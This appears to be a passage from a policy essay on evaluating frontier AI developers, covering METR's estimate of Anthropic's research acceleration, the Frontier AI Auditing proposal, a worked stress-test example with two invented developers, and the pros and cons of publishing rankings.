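| 1.7 | Anthropic, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | speed-up of progress |
| 1.9 (range 1.5 to 2.8) | METR, in November | growth of Anthropic's capability index, including unreleased models |
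| about 12 | Anthropic staff, in informal polls | their own productivity with the best internal model |

METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and one person's productivity isn't the pace of a whole company. The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes largely from newer models that the public can't use. An outsider who repeated METR's calculation using only released models would therefore estimate a slower pace for the company.

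The first two rows show how much an assessment can depend on which version of a report someone has read. Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version of its report, its central estimate was a factor just below two, and it called a factor above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but held that those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

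METR said its figure could be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and so may exaggerate real progress, and because growth may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. The figure could also prove too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it wasn't confident in its final view.

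Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that it removed most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since a more transparent study could have sped up the race it was warning about, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's business.

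Critics also questioned METR's independence, because it needs the companies' cooperation to do such studies. Mother Jones reported that one of the study's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that a researcher in this position must withdraw. No METR employee held Anthropic shares at the time, but METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR is funded by donations and refuses payment for its work, although companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to and free use of their models.

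Later in November, OpenAI published a study of its own pace. Mother Jones reported that it found only a small increase on a measure similar to METR's main one. The difference from METR's result for Anthropic does not establish that Anthropic uses AI in its research far better than OpenAI does, because OpenAI assessed itself, METR assessed only Anthropic, and the two measures were not identical. The choice of index can matter a lot. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on advances in mathematics. A company that had improved mostly at coding would look faster on Anthropic's index than on Epoch AI's.

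A single team could settle the question if it had equal access to both companies and scored them on the same index. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a related plan to assess each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combine the results across the industry. Companies may open their records more willingly if only the combined result is published, but readers couldn't use that result to compare companies.

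### What auditors could check

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts with secure access to private information verify AI developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. Similarly, a company's accounts are believable partly because an outside auditor has seen the records behind them.

They want auditors to examine the whole company and not just its models. A harmless-looking model can still cause damage if the company guards it poorly or lets it act freely on internal systems before release. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk:

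- deliberate misuse
- AI systems that behave in ways nobody intended
- theft of models or data
- wider social effects, such as addiction to AI

The proposal has four levels of assurance to show how much an audit proves. The first is current best practice, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a minimum for all frontier developers. At the second, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's own statements and assess the company more broadly. The researchers recommend that the leading developers reach this level soon. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers say nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level, and they want governments, companies and philanthropists to fund the necessary research.

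Several of their rules would address the complaints about the METR study. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and they would disclose financial relationships. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and industry. A company could still publish a redacted report, but its board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full text. In Anthropic's case, a regulator could then have checked METR's reasoning without giving other developers a road map. Audit conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed, for example after a serious incident or a new release.

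Many contributors to the proposal belong to organisations that assess AI companies or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research and SaferAI. They know the problems firsthand, but their organisations would also benefit from demand for audits. The proposal partly addresses this conflict of interest by calling for a body to supervise the auditors.

An audit alone wouldn't show which of two developers would cope better with disruption, because none of the four risks covers a chip shortage or a loss of access to funding. But the auditors would see how a company allocates its compute and who makes its decisions, which is some of the information a stress test needs. A regulator could add cash positions and supplier contracts to the audit, then test every developer with the same scenario and model.

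### How a ranking can flip

Even a test that met all four conditions might not produce a stable ranking. In an invented example, two AI developers, North and South, have 60 and 35 in cash. Each year, North takes in 60, pays 60 for compute under binding contracts and spends 20 on everything else. South takes in 20, pays 10 for compute and spends 15 on everything else. A regulator gives both developers the same two one-year scenarios. Investors provide no new money in either scenario. Sales hold up in the first and halve in the second.

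| Result after a year | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Cash left, no new funding | 40 | 30 |
| Cash left, no new funding and sales halve | 10 | 20 |
| Time until the remaining cash runs out, no new funding | 2 years | 6 years |
| Time until the remaining cash runs out, no new funding and sales halve | 2 months | 16 months |

North has more cash left in the first scenario, and South has more in the second. If the regulator averages the two scenarios with equal weights, the companies tie at 25. North ranks first if the first scenario gets more than half the weight, and South ranks first if it gets less. The ranking depends just as much on the outcome measure. South wins in both scenarios if the companies are judged by how long their remaining cash would last.

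An unchecked claim can change the ranking too. Suppose North tells the regulator that it could cancel compute contracts worth 15 if sales fell. It would then have 25 left when sales halve, and the most cash in both scenarios. If the supplier could refuse, North would have only 10 left. Real contracts contain such clauses, including some of Anthropic's. The regulator would have to read the contracts, as the Fed examines loan data, because North has an incentive to describe them favorably.

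The example also follows the Fed in assuming that companies carry on as before. That makes North and South comparable, but it leaves out how they might change their conduct under financial pressure, which a regulator may care about most. A developer two months from running out of money might cut its safety testing or release an unfinished model to attract customers. The regulator could ask each company what it would do, but nobody could check the answers in advance. The Fed builds its models using decades of banks' loan losses from real recessions, but there is no similar record of how AI developers behave when money runs out, so a stress test can reveal much more about their finances than about their conduct.

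### Should anyone publish rankings?

Supporters of rating argue that it puts pressure on companies. When one company adopts a practice, others find it harder to call that practice impossible. Stelling and colleagues make this point with their peer ceiling, because a company could score three times the median just by copying what its competitors already do. Ratings also let investors and regulators track companies over time, and a company whose rating falls has to explain why.

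Outside reviews have led to changes. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version in line with its revised review. After the November study, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was moving, along with new safety and security measures. Neither case needed a ranking, so they are evidence for the value of outside scrutiny more than for the value of ranking developers.

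Reviews can also give early warning. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected Anthropic to be speeding up so much. If people who study the subject full-time were surprised, regulators and the public probably knew even less. An estimate as imprecise as 1.5 to 2.8 is still far more useful than not knowing that anything had changed.

A stronger objection to published ratings is that companies that know how they are scored can improve their scores without becoming safer, for instance by adding a paragraph on internal audit to a framework. Financial supervision provides a more serious example. The American regulator of the giant mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published the stress model that determined how much capital they needed, and left it almost unchanged for years. The economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen later found that the model badly underestimated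 defaults and assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The government had to take over both companies in 2008.

Keeping a test's details secret helps prevent gaming, but it makes the results harder to challenge. The Fed long kept much of its stress-test modelling private so that banks could not shape their balance sheets to fit the test. Banks complained that they couldn't see why they had to hold more capital, and sued. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and asking for comments on them and on its scenarios. An AI regulator would face the same choice, and publishing some of the details could also help a developer's competitors.

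A precise score can also give false confidence. The Belgian-French bank Dexia comfortably passed the European stress test of July 2011 but needed a government rescue that October. A customer who saw that one developer scored 62 and another 58 would probably choose the first, even if a small change in the weights would reverse the ranking.

A regulator can avoid much of this by publishing the results for each scenario without adding them up. She could call one developer stronger than another only if it did better in every scenario and on every measure she had chosen beforehand. South would not count as stronger than North, because North has more cash left in the first scenario. She could also collect the companies' data before revealing the year's scenarios, so that nobody could prepare for them. In the example, her most useful finding would be that North has two months of cash left after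 a year of halved sales, unless its supplier lets it cancel. North's board could respond by renegotiating the contract, and its customers could ask whether it had done so.
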